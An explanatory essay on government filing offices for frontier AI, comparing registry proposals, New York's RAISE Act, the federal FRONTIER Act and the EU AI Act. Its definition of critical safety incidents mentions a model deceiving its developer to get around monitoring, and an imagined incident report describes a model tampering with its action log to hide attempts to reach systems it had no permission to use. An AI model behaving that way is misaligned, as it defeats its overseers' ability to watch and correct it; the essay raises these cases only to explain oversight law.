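# Mandatory filing offices for frontier AI: training runs, incidents and safety cases

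## What is a filing office, and how much judgement can it be given?

A filing office is a government office to which the law requires people or companies to send specified documents. Company and land registries are familiar examples. Governments have recently begun to set up filing offices for artificial intelligence. In California, AI developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and in the European Union they report them to the European AI Office. New York is adding an office inside its Department of Financial Services under a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some filing offices can only stamp a date on a document, while others can forbid the activity it describes.

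These developers build frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI systems. A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Legislators needed to pick out the largest models without naming them, so they used the amount of computation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion). This kind of cut-off is called a compute threshold. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that California's law SB 53 uses the same figure and the EU's safety rules start at 10^25. A developer can estimate the number before a run begins, which is useful for a law meant to provide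 early notice. But the threshold measures a model's size, which is at best a proxy for the danger it poses.

The New York and California laws both put heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", defined as a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Developers might file reports of critical safety incidents, or safety cases. A critical safety incident is an event that a statute lists and requires developers to report. New York's list includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For instance, a developer might argue that a model can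 safely answer the public's chemistry questions because it failed every test of weapons knowledge and filters catch the requests that those tests missed. An incident report mostly states facts, whereas the reader of a safety case has to decide whether to accept its conclusion.

Governments want such filings because developers know things about their models that officials don't, such as how much computation a run used, how the model scored on tests of dangerous capabilities, and what it did during the weeks when only employees could use it. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) observed in *AI Model Registries* that governments had to rely on what developers volunteered. New York's legislators gave much the same reason in the findings that open their act. They noted that the major developers already publish safety frameworks, but that not every developer provides consistent and sufficient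 information. They also wanted the authorities to hear about incidents promptly.

Another, more basic reason to require filings is that nobody can sue or fine a developer without knowing who it is and where to send the summons. A simple filing is enough to establish this. McKernon and colleagues point out that a company registering with the state has to name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf. Learning whether a model is dangerous takes more, because the developer has to write down what it knows, and someone in the office has to understand it and be free to act on it.

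### Ministerial and discretionary duties

A ministerial duty is one that an official must perform once set conditions are met, without judging the merits. ("Ministerial" here is closer in meaning to "clerical" and does not refer to government ministers.) A discretionary duty or power leaves the official to judge whether or how to act. For example, a planning officer exercises discretion when deciding whether a proposed extension would spoil the street. US judges are much more willing to order an official to perform a ministerial duty than to tell one how to use discretion.

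The company registrar, in most US states the secretary of state, is among the clearest examples of a ministerial officer. The *Model Business Corporation Act* (2016) is a template that state legislatures can enact more or less whole. Thirty-three jurisdictions had adopted all or substantially all of it by the time of the American Bar Association's *Model Business Corporation Act Annotated* (2020). Under section 1.25, if a document meets the Act's requirements, the secretary of state "shall file it", and the section describes this duty as ministerial. Anyone can see whether a document meets the general requirements: it must be in English, contain the required information, be signed by the right person and come with the fee.

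The registrar must file a new company's articles even if they include a clause the registrar believes to be illegal. The Act's Official Comment explicitly extends this to provisions the registrar thinks irrelevant or unauthorised. If the registrar refuses to file a document, the registrar returns it within five days with a written reason. The filer can then ask a court to compel the filing, and the court can decide quickly because the question is narrow.

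Filing therefore certifies very little. A certified copy is conclusive evidence that the original is on file, and the record shows when it arrived. Under section 1.25, neither filing nor refusal creates a presumption that the document complies with the Act or that its contents are correct. Under Oregon's version, *Oregon Revised Statutes 60.017*, the secretary need not check the "legality or truth" of submitted documents.

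The filing office leaves the truth of a document to others. Section 1.29 of the Model Act makes it a crime to sign a document knowing that it is materially false and intending it to be filed. The state's attorney general, or anyone whom a provision harms, can also challenge it in court. The New Hampshire General Court's *Filing Duty of Secretary of State* requires staff who find defects in a recorded document to tell the filer in writing, even though they may have no power to refuse the document for those defects.

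The office that records security interests works under even tighter limits. A security interest is a lender's claim on a borrower's property as collateral for a debt. To warn other lenders, the lender files a short notice called a financing statement, which identifies the borrower, the lender and the collateral. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, another template that US states enact with local changes, governs how the office handles these statements.

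New York's version of section 9-516, *What Constitutes Filing; Effectiveness of Filing* (New York State Senate online code, 2014), lists seven grounds for refusing a filing. They cover a filing sent by the wrong method, a missing fee, a record that the office cannot index (for example, because it doesn't name the debtor), missing details about the lender, the debtor or an assignee, and a renewal outside its six-month window. Nearly all of these are yes-or-no questions. The main exception is for filings in local land records, where someone has to judge whether the description of the property is "sufficient".

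Section 9-520, *Acceptance and Refusal to Accept Record* (2014) in the New York State Senate's code, requires the office to refuse a record on any listed ground and forbids it to refuse on any other. For most filings, the office has two business days to give its reason. Its decision doesn't settle the record's legal effect. A wrongly refused record still takes effect, except against a buyer of the collateral who reasonably relied on its absence from the files. A record that the office accepts but should have refused can also be effective.

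The drafters chose this arrangement in reaction to how some filing offices had behaved under the older law. According to the Official Comment printed in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Adopt the Model Revised Article 9 Secured Transactions*, some had thought they had to review the form and content of financing statements, and some had imposed conditions that were not in the statute. Under the revised article the office "is not expected to make legal judgments". It may not even ask whether the borrower authorised the filing. The drafters left it to the people who search the register to work out what a record means, as another comment in the same text explains.

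In practice, "no discretion" means very little discretion, over small things. For example, under the Oregon Secretary of State's *filing officer action chart*, clerks accept a form even if the filer has ticked both of two boxes intended as alternatives, while Utah rejects it. A similar chart from IACA, an association of officials who run such offices, lists several options for some problems because its members could not agree on one.

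Legislatures can also widen a filing office's power to reject filings later. *Bogus Filings* (Powell, 2017) described how prisoners and others had used the open filing system to file false claims against public officials and bank employees, and counted at least 20 jurisdictions that had responded by letting the office reject a filing on suspicion of fraud or another improper purpose. At least six allowed rejection where the same individual appeared as both debtor and lender. Software can apply that rule by comparing two names, but a clerk who rejects a filing on suspicion of fraud has to judge what the document is for, and so is no longer doing a purely ministerial job.

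### A ladder of six steps

The terms "ministerial" and "discretionary" are too coarse for comparing whole offices, because an official might do several things between stamping a document and ruling on it. The ladder below ranks offices by how much they may or must do with what they receive.

1. Accept and record. The office takes in the document, notes when it came and keeps it. Nobody has to open it.
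2. Check completeness. The office confirms that every required part is there and sends the filing back if one is missing. It doesn't ask whether any part is right. The company registrar and the security-interest office belong here, apart from the states whose suspicion rules Powell describes.
3. Be obliged to read. An official must review the contents, though the duty carries no power over the filer.
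4. Demand more information. The office may ask for things the original filing did not have to contain. European Commission guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, warn that developers who stay outside the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may receive more of these requests.
5. Find the content inadequate and order changes. The office judges whether the filing, or the conduct it describes, is good enough, and can compel the developer to do better.
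6. Approve before the activity may start. The developer needs the office's permission, which is to say a licence, and has to wait for it.

A request for a missing page is still a completeness check (step 2), because the law already required that page. A demand for further information (step 4) requires officials who understand the subject well enough to notice that something is odd and decide what would explain it, even though they have not yet ruled on anything. Substantive review, meaning a judgement of whether the content is true, sound or good enough, becomes legally binding on the developer at step 5.

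Steps 5 and 6 can involve exactly the same judgement, but they differ in who bears the consequences of delay. If the office can only order changes, the model is already running and keeps running until the office acts. If the developer needs approval first, the developer has to wait for the office. A rule that nobody may act before filing is weaker than a rule requiring approval. For example, a corporation does not exist until its articles are filed, but the registrar has no power to decide whether it should exist.

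The order isn't fixed, since a statute could let an office demand information without obliging anyone there to read the filings. The word "shall" in a statute also doesn't show that a duty is ministerial. An official who must read the filings still has to judge what matters in them.

One office can be on different steps for different filings, so its step has to be stated for each kind of filing. New York's office must review the incident reports that developers send, but only "may" review those from the public, so a member of the public can count on no more than step 1. The US Food and Drug Administration covers a much wider range of steps. McKernon and colleagues describe food facilities that register little beyond a name, an address, contact details and food categories, and note that the agency's registries also support its approval of products before sale. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals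 regulation, suppliers register substances with safety data, which the European Chemicals Agency and the member states evaluate, and substances of high concern also need special authorisation.

Discretion over the form of a filing also differs from discretion over its merit. An official who requires answers to go into an online form, in a set order, is not judging whether any answer is acceptable. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, the secretary of state can make only five kinds of form compulsory. New York's AI office has far more discretion. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large frontier developers (defined there as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to file a disclosure statement with all the information the office requires, in whatever form it prescribes.

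Power over the form of a filing can become power over its substance, because the official who writes the questions decides what the developer has to reveal. Requiring an address is harmless. But if an office requires the developer to demonstrate that its safeguards are adequate, and treats the filing as incomplete until someone is convinced, it is conducting a substantive review. The drafters of Article 9 anticipated this. Under their comment on section 9-516, which is also in the Maine Legislature's text, an office may set rules on security, authentication and how a record is sent, but may not use them to add substantive requirements.

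### The same report on each step

New York's reporting mechanism includes four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. In an imaginary one-page report, a developer writes that on March 3, outside any test, a model its engineers were using internally altered the log of its actions, hiding attempts to reach systems it had no permission to use. The developer believes this meets the definition and says it has since locked the log.

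At an office that only accepts and records filings, a server timestamps each filing and stores it. Even this is useful, because if a developer reports a problem in March and later denies having known about it then, the filing is evidence against the denial.

A completeness check adds a clerk, or more likely a few lines of code, to confirm that all four items are present. The office returns a report that doesn't state whether the use was internal, but accepts one that gives a weak reason for classifying the event as an incident or describes the event wrongly.

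If the office must read what it receives, an official sees that the page omits how long the model had been altering the log before anyone noticed. She can record the question and, if the law allows, alert another agency, but she cannot make the developer answer. If the office can also require the developer to provide more information, she asks for the original logs and a list of the systems the model tried to reach. The developer's answer shows that the model had been altering the log for nineteen days.

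If an office can find a filing's content inadequate, its staff might conclude that locking one log leaves the model free to tamper with others, and order the developer to move its monitoring onto machines the model cannot access. The staff might be wrong, since the developer's engineers know the system far better, but the order would still bind the developer unless someone overturned it.

Prior approval is a poor fit for incident reports because the incident has already happened, so approval has to apply to what the developer wants to do next. The office could require the developer to stop using the model internally until an official agrees that the repair is sound. The one-page report would not be enough for that decision, and the developer would have to file an argument, with evidence, that the model is safe to switch back on.

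## What did the first proposals for frontier AI registries want recorded?

The early proposals for a frontier AI filing office were about models rather than incidents. In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) called on governments to keep registers of the largest generative models in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They pointed out that even the developers could only guess at what their rivals had built. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published the proposal. Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

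### The Carnegie proposal

The proposed threshold combined size with capability and sat near GPT-4 or slightly above it. Size could mean the computation used in training or the number of parameters (weights). But a developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it, so a threshold that also depends on capability gives the developer little warning that it will have to file.

Each filing would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The developer would keep the model itself and the data files. Because filings would cover only known capabilities, a developer that has run few tests would have little to disclose about what its model can do.

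The authors suggested a secure office inside the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Officials would have to keep trade secrets in the filings confidential but could share other information with the public. The authors contrasted their plan with the draft EU AI Act of the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database. They argued that some protection for commercial details encourages innovation.

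Under the plan, nobody could lawfully deploy an unregistered model or use its services. A bank buying access to a model would therefore have a reason to ask for proof of registration. A developer that hadn't registered its model would lose careful customers even if no official knew the model existed.

The proposal set no filing deadline. Its ban applies to deployment and use, so a developer would have to register before serving its first customer but could apparently finish the training run first. That fits oddly with the proposal's stated aim of finding out who is training the most sophisticated models.

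Hadfield and colleagues wanted substantial penalties for "inadequate or deceptive disclosures", with removal from the register as the minimum. Since using an unregistered model would be illegal, removal would take the model off the market. How much the office would judge depends on what counts as "inadequate". An official might only check for completeness and call a filing inadequate when a field is blank (step 2 of the ladder). She might also call it inadequate when the description of the training data is too vague to be useful, in which case she is judging the content and can force the developer to improve it (step 5).

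However, she would be judging the quality of the disclosure, not the safety of the model. Under the proposal, registration would not necessarily bring any other substantive requirements for the time being. A developer that candidly reported a dangerous capability would have met its duty to the registry, although other laws might still stop it from selling the model.

Hadfield later proposed the same design in Canada, where Parliament was considering an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27. Hadfield (2023), in *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*, argued that the act dealt with harms to individuals but neglected systemic ones, such as trading algorithms destabilising a financial market. The government expected to need about two years to write detailed regulations after the act passed. She wanted basic infrastructure in place as soon as possible,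 and a registry was simple enough to provide it.

When she appeared before the committee on January 29, 2024, MP Jean-Denis Garon asked her what companies would have to report and whether they might see the registry as a business risk. According to the House of Commons of Canada transcript (2024), she answered that anyone proposing to deploy a large model would tell the government what they had built, its size, its known capabilities and the kinds of data used to train it. Only governments would see the answers. She called this a starting point and mentioned no test that a model would have to pass.

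She wanted somebody to judge AI systems, but not the registry. At the same hearing she recommended "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses private regulators and AI companies must hire one of them. Hadfield's written brief adds that a company could choose its regulator and switch if it was unhappy, while the government would set the outcomes and audit the regulators. Her example for the committee was facial recognition: an approved third party might verify that a system is equally accurate across different groups of people. The registry would tell the government which models exist, and specialists elsewhere would work out whether a given system met the standard. (Bill C-27 never became law.)

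### The 2024 specification

In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues, a group that included Hadfield, turned the Carnegie idea into something close to a specification. Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. The group judged that tests of AI capability were not yet good enough to decide who has to register, so they relied mostly on measures of size. In their worked example, a developer would have to register a model that met any one of four conditions:

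- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the training data came to at least 10^14 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one);
- the model uses at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning the parameters at work on a given input and not the total it contains;
- training took at least 10^23 operations, and the model either learned mainly from data in a high-risk field or has shown that it makes dangerous work in that field easier.

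The high-risk fields were nuclear and radiological technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks, and autonomous replication (a model copying itself and acquiring resources without human help). The condition for these fields would cover a specialised biology model trained with a thousandth of the computation used for a general one. The thresholds were chosen to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation.

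The filing itself is much longer than the Carnegie version.

| Subject | What the developer files | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact | Senior staff, ownership and major clients are optional extras |
| Openness | Licence terms; whether users can get the weights, training data or source code | |
| Size | Total parameters and average active parameters | Total accurate to within 10% |
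| Computation | Operations used in training, including later fine-tuning | Within 10% of an independent assessment |
| Training data | Number of tokens; types of data, ticked from a list | Tokens accurate to within 5%; no sources or copyright status at first |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, notable innovations | Not enough detail to copy the model |
| Evaluations | Method and results of any tests the developer ran | |
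| Other | Hardware, security, the model's functions, monitoring after release | Hardware in general terms only |

A clerk can check most of the identity fields, and software can check that the numbers are there, but the architecture description is harder to check. McKernon and colleagues wanted it to be detailed enough for an expert to tell the model from similar ones that perform differently, but not detailed enough for a competitor to replicate it. They admitted that regulators would struggle to verify such descriptions and that this could tempt developers to stay vague. A developer could complete the form by writing "a transformer with several proprietary improvements", but only someone who understands transformers (the standard design for language models) could judge whether that answer is adequate.

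The computation field has a similar problem. Requiring the figure to be within 10% of an independent assessment only works if somebody makes the assessment, and that person needs to know what hardware the developer used and for how long. The office would sometimes have to ask for records missing from the original filing, which is step 4.

The evaluations field covers only tests that the developer chose to run, because the registry was not meant to impose new ones. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a cyberattack could leave that part empty, and an official who noticed the blank could infer that the developer had not tested for it.

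#### When to file, and when to file again

Developers would have to register before giving the public access to a model. McKernon and colleagues gave two main reasons for not requiring registration earlier. A developer in the middle of training doesn't yet know the model's capabilities or how much computation fine-tuning will take, so early filings would be unreliable. They would also create a lot of paperwork about models that never reach the public.

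They acknowledged a drawback to this, since a model can do harm before release, for instance if its developer loses control of it during testing or someone steals the weights. Other industries file earlier. Drug companies register new drugs before clinical trials, pesticide makers register before manufacture, and nuclear facilities undergo review from the design phase onwards. They thought governments should eventually be able to see AI development equally early, but that this would take much more government infrastructure and more cooperation from developers.

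Developers also release many variants of one model, and GPT-3 alone had at least fifty. The authors borrowed a solution from drug registration, where one entry can cover the same medicine in several strengths. A developer could register a "family" of models, described by its most capable member on each measure. A new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded the previous maximum by some margin (the authors suggested 20%). If the largest registered model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a successor at 2.2 × 10^26 would only need its name added, while one at 2.5 × 10^26 would need a full filing.

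Developers would have an incentive to put all their models into one family. To counter this, the strictest requirement that applied to any model in a family would apply to all of them, so even a harmless model would be subject to the security requirements for the most dangerous one. Any model released more than two years after the first registration would need a new family, and developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

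#### Confidentiality and enforcement

The paper recommended that the registry be "pragmatically confidential and secure", both to protect trade secrets and because details of how a developer trained its model could help others build a similar one without the knowledge to do it safely.

The main sanction came from the Carnegie plan, which would let customers use only registered models. Fines set as a percentage of the developer's annual turnover would reinforce this restriction.

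The design is at step 2, except for the fields that need an expert reader. McKernon and colleagues explicitly excluded licences and mandatory safety standards from the registry. They thought those tools suit mature industries, where regulators understand how to reduce the risks. They considered AI evaluations and laboratory security still too immature for officials to enforce standards with confidence.

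But their comparisons with other industries don't entirely support such a light design. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, laboratories disclose which agents they handle, who has access to them and how they keep them secure. Inspectors then verify these disclosures, and the program runs background checks on key people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a registry of products that contain nuclear material and also inspects their manufacturers regularly. Registration is clearly normal in risky industries, but it is less clear that it does much good alone, since both of these programs also include inspections.

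### The federal attempt

Meanwhile, the US federal government had tried to collect filings on training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. According to McKernon and colleagues, the order required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

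If the model also had dual-use capabilities, meaning it could serve both military and civilian ends, the developer had to further report its current and planned training and the physical and digital security around it. It also had to report who owned the weights, how they were protected, and the results of any relevant red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers did not need approval before training.

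In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, proposed a rule requiring developers to file quarterly reports. Each report would cover the developer's qualifying activities in that quarter and those it expected in the next six months.

The proposed rule differs from the registry proposals most importantly in its six-month forecast. Suppose a developer starts a large training run in March, finishes it in June, uses the model internally over the summer and releases it in October. Under the rule, the developer would include the planned run in its report for the previous October to December, so the government could know about the run before it began. A registry that requires filing before public deployment might receive its first document in October, after employees had been using the model for months.

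McKernon and colleagues criticised the quarterly schedule because they thought it would put constant administrative pressure on laboratories and was unlikely to capture safety information that their own twice-yearly updates would miss. They may be right about the frequency, but their updates concern models that developers have already registered. Two reports a year, each covering the next six months, would halve the paperwork and still give notice of most large runs, except those a developer planned and started between reports.

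The rule was still only a proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, ending the reporting duty, so nobody found out how well it would work. No existing model had reached the main threshold when McKernon and colleagues published their report, so the episode provides very little evidence about whether such filings are useful. The duty was easy to remove because it rested on an executive order, which the next president could revoke by signing another. A statute would be harder to undo, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would create a registration duty by statute.

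### Does a list protect anybody?

McKernon and colleagues largely accept the objection that recording a dangerous model's name and size doesn't make it less dangerous. They describe the registry primarily as a support for future regulation, not as a stand-alone regulation. They argue that the government needs an overview of the field before it can regulate sensibly, and that a list helps enforce existing laws, such as export controls and bans on biological weapons. They also expect the registry to give civil servants technical expertise that is now concentrated in industry.

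Most of these benefits depend on somebody reading the filings, which neither proposal makes compulsory. Checking filings for empty fields will not forecast where AI is heading or make a clerk an expert on model evaluations. The reply to the objection is fairly convincing if the office has skilled staff who study the filings. If it has only a server and a part-time administrator, the objection is mostly right, although the government would at least know whom to call in an emergency. The proposed office was clearly meant to have skilled staff, since the plan was for specialists to learn to interpret and criticise safety tests, but a legislature could copy the list of fields without funding those specialists.

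McKernon and colleagues say that the registry is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also list measures it could make possible, including licences, compulsory audits, restricted access to the most powerful models and mandatory off switches. These statements can both be true, because a government might read the filings and decide that it needs none of these measures. Still, a developer that expects such rules has a reason to resist the registry or stay out of it.

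Todd Bailey, a lawyer at Scale AI, a Canadian body that funds industrial AI projects, spoke at the same House of Commons of Canada hearing as Hadfield. He predicted that developers would respond to the US threshold by building models just below it, as liquor stores cluster at the borders of dry counties in the American South. He added that smaller models might cause some of the same harms, or worse.

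A leading developer seems unlikely to accept a weaker model just to avoid filling in a form, but this becomes much more plausible if registration brings audits or a licence. So the more useful the registry is as a basis for later rules, the stronger the incentive to stay under the threshold. Using several thresholds helps a little, because a developer that limits computation may still exceed the threshold for data or parameters.

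A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time, even when nobody is trying to evade it. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with roughly 1.3 to 1.6 × 10^25 two years later, and would not have to register it on the basis of computation. They recommend revising the thresholds continually, which requires someone with the power to change them and enough understanding of the field to choose the new numbers.

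Hadfield and colleagues also argued that if registration were mandatory, scrupulous developers would register and the few who didn't would stand out as candidates for investigation. For that to work, the government needs another way to learn that an unregistered model exists. Customers who ask for proof of registration could provide one, but a company that trains a large model and uses it only for its own research has no customers for it.

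## What must developers file about themselves and their training runs?

New York has since made registration compulsory, although its form is much shorter than the one McKernon and colleagues designed. A large frontier developer must tell the state who it is, where its offices are, who owns it and whom to contact. The statute does not include models in this list, and the federal FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, copies the list almost word for word. In the European Union, developers must instead report each general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^25 operations, often before the training has finished. A government that only registers developers may not know that a large training run is under way.

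### New York's disclosure statement

Developers file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under the definitions in the New York State Senate's text, DIGIT reports to the department's superintendent.

The duty to register comes from section 1428 of the state's General Business Law. From January 1, 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" wholly or partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The $500 million revenue threshold includes the revenue of affiliates, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. Under section 1428, which the New York State Senate publishes online, the statement must identify:

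- the developer and every name under which it does business;
- its principal place of business and each office it has in New York;
- its major owners;
- three contacts, the first of whom answers inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies.

The ownership rule is much stricter for private companies than for listed ones. A private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the previous five years. A listed developer must name only those who own at least 50%. Most listed companies have no such owner, so this part of their form will usually be blank, though a developer that is a subsidiary of a listed company will name its parent there. The gap matters less because US securities law already makes investors disclose stakes above 5% in listed companies.

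A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or the reported information changes materially. A laboratory that moves its headquarters would have to file again, but one that trains a model ten times larger than its last would not, because the four items don't include model size.

DIGIT could perhaps change this, because it prescribes the form and the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". Read broadly, those words let DIGIT ask about more than the four items, including planned training runs. A developer might reply that the four items define what the statement is for, so DIGIT can only ask for details of them. The broad reading seems more natural, because the quoted words would add very little on the narrow one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that DIGIT also has authority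 to make rules. So the state could probably start collecting reports on training runs without passing another law.

Section 1428 requires neither approval from DIGIT nor a waiting period, so a developer can start training the same day it files and pays. Registration therefore reaches step 2 of the ladder at most, and even that step is only implied. A statement without the required information arguably doesn't count as a disclosure statement, but the section doesn't require anyone to check.

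A large frontier developer must also pay its share of the cost of administering the act, and one that refuses is operating unlawfully even if its statement is complete. The department divides the whole cost among these developers "in pro rata shares", though the section doesn't define what the shares are in proportion to. As a rough guide to the amount, Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the state budget for implementing the act at $10.4 million. If eight developers split that equally, each would pay $1.3 million, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models.

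DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The section does not specify whether it may also publish the names of their owners. A bank could use the list to check its AI supplier, much as Hadfield and colleagues imagined, but section 1428 does not stop the bank from using an unregistered developer's model.

### The portal and the deadline

Governor Kathy Hochul announced in September 2026 that registration would begin in November (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). DIGIT's portal opened on November 10 (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). Large developers, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says include OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by January 1, 2027. To register, a company sets up access to the portal, confirms that the person filing is authorised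 to act for it, and submits the disclosure information (National Law Review).

The deadline is the day the law takes effect, because section 1428 has no grace period. A covered developer whose model is in use in New York on January 1 must already have its statement on file. The state therefore had to open the portal before that date, and developers got a little over seven weeks to file.

### The federal version

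The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would create a similar register at the Department of Commerce, run by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its registration rule, in section 4(k), differs from New York's mainly in when developers file and which developers count as large.

| | New York, section 1428 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) |
|---|---|---|
| Money threshold | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over the previous 36 months |
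| First filing | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | One year after enactment or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later |
| Regular renewal | Every two years | Every year |
| What the fees cover | Administering the whole act | Administering the register |
| Public list | Yes, without contact details | Yes, without contact details |

The federal and New York financial thresholds would cover different companies. A laboratory that has earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would have to register with the Commerce Department but not in New York. A software company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $400 million on AI over three years would have to register only in New York, if it managed to train a frontier model on that budget. A laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and nothing on sale would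 not have to register with either. The federal revenue test seems to add little, since a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI can afford to register.

The tests also cover different periods. In New York, a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in June 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, because only the previous calendar year counts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to check the previous 36 months on the first day of every month. To limit creative accounting, the bill counts AI spending whether the company expenses it immediately or writes it off over several years, and it includes spending by affiliates.

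(The bill has a higher tier as well, for "very large" frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. They register in the same way, but must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to assess their safety measures.)

The Under Secretary could prescribe the form's format, but section 4(k) has no equivalent of New York's "all the information required by the office". She would therefore have a weaker basis than DIGIT has for adding a question about training runs.

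She could also raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This is odd because the bill tells her to consider improvements in algorithms when setting the thresholds, and these are a reason to lower the computation threshold, as McKernon and colleagues' figures showed. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations turned out to be as dangerous as today's frontier models, she would have to ask Congress to change the law.

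### What would happen to the state offices?

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it the same day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September 9. The bill will expire if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, although its sponsors can reintroduce it.

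Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and safety incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that only use AI systems, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, the clause is aimed at closely related state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

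DIGIT would clearly be at risk of losing its incident reports and the safety frameworks that New York law makes developers publish. The disclosure statement is a less clear case, because a company's address and shareholders are not information about how it manages catastrophic risk. The bill refers to compulsory "registration" in connection with developing a model only in its definition of auditing and verification, so New York could argue that it does not cover a simple register of companies. New York could also argue that sending in an address is not a "substantive" obligation, or that an existing law is not "new". The drafting leaves room for these arguments, though they might fail because the sponsors' purpose is plain.

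Winning that argument would not help New York much. DIGIT would still have an up-to-date list of companies' phone numbers, but it could no longer require those companies to report incidents. It also could not easily add training runs to its form, because section 9 specifically covers disclosure to a state about a model's training where that relates to catastrophic risk.

Developers would not have to register federally until at least a year after enactment, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents. Section 9 has no such delay, so it would presumably apply at once. If Congress passed the bill as introduced, there could be about six months with no working federal or state system for reporting incidents, and a year in which the only register was whatever part of New York's had survived. Congress could easily fix this by delaying section 9 until the federal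 office is ready.

In exchange, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident and risk reports that developers send to the Under Secretary. The reports would not go to state filing offices such as DIGIT, and the arrangement does not cover disclosure statements.

### The European rule

Under the EU AI Act, the duty to file depends on the model. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. This classes it as a model with "systemic risk", which carries extra safety duties. Article 52 requires the provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market) to notify the European Commission, whose AI Office deals with these models, without delay and within two weeks at the latest.

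The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or when it becomes known that it will. The second trigger matters more in practice, because a developer has to reserve thousands of chips for a large run months ahead. According to Recital 112 of the act, providers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.

The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, including at least an estimate of the computation. The provider may also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission then has to judge the substance of that argument, but its review is limited to this one question. If it rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk class, but training can continue because the provider doesn't need permission to start or finish the run.

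If the Commission learns of a model that a developer should have reported but didn't, it can designate the model as having systemic risk. It also publishes a list of models with systemic risk, whereas New York and the Commerce Department would publish lists of companies. The Commission can raise or lower the computation threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, while the FRONTIER Act allows only increases.

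But the EU rule has a gap that the US ones partly fill. It applies only to companies that place models on the EU market, and a laboratory in California that trains a model purely for its own research may never do so. New York's rule and the federal bill both cover developing a frontier model, so a laboratory above the money thresholds would have to register even if no one outside the company ever used the model or knew about it.

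### Should developers register themselves or their runs?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that rules for frontier AI apply to companies rather than individual models. A company would be covered based on something like its total spending on AI research and development, rather than the computation used to train a particular model.

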